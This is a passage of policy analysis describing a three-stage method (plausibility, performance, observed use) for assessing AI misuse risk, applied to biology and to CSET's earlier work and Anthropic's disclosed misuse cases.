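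The method has three stages:

- **Plausibility:** whether the system can do the harmful task at all. Experts usually test this by trying to make it do so.
- **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does the task, compared with the other tools available to a bad actor.
- **Observed use:** whether people actually misuse it, who they are, what they do with it and how often.

Biology is one of Goldstein and Sastry's main examples. They consider it premature to draw conclusions about risk from the 2023 classroom exercise, which had no comparison with a search engine. In their terms, the exercise reached the first stage but not the second.

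Batalis had interpreted the exercise the same way before the method existed, and she and Venkatram make a similar distinction between ability and usefulness in their comment to NIST. Parts of CSET's biology work therefore resemble the method, but neither that comment nor the 2024 map applies the three stages to a named model and a defined misuse. The later bioeconomy studies address other questions.

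Goldstein and Sastry's method would have corrected two weaknesses in Batalis's explainer. Batalis assessed "chatbots" as a class, whereas the method assesses one system at a time, so each new model needs a new judgement. The explainer also considered only the tools available in one autumn, with no safety margin for later improvements. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that if a model almost manages a harmful task, and further training or better tools might let it succeed, evaluators can already treat the misuse as plausible.

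The method doesn't produce a probability, and the evaluator has to decide how close is close enough. CSET says the method covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research. That is a serious omission for biology, where the main reason to worry about an unlikely attack is that a contagious pathogen could kill an enormous number of people.

Even so, it organises the evidence of 2026 quite well. Plausibility is no longer in much doubt for chatbots, the uplift trials are evidence about performance, and the five cases Anthropic disclosed are evidence about observed use.

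It is hardest to find out how often such misuse happens, because no company sees what people ask an open model that they run on their own computers. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that journalists and independent investigators look for misuse of those models, for example by monitoring criminal forums and reading leaked chat logs.
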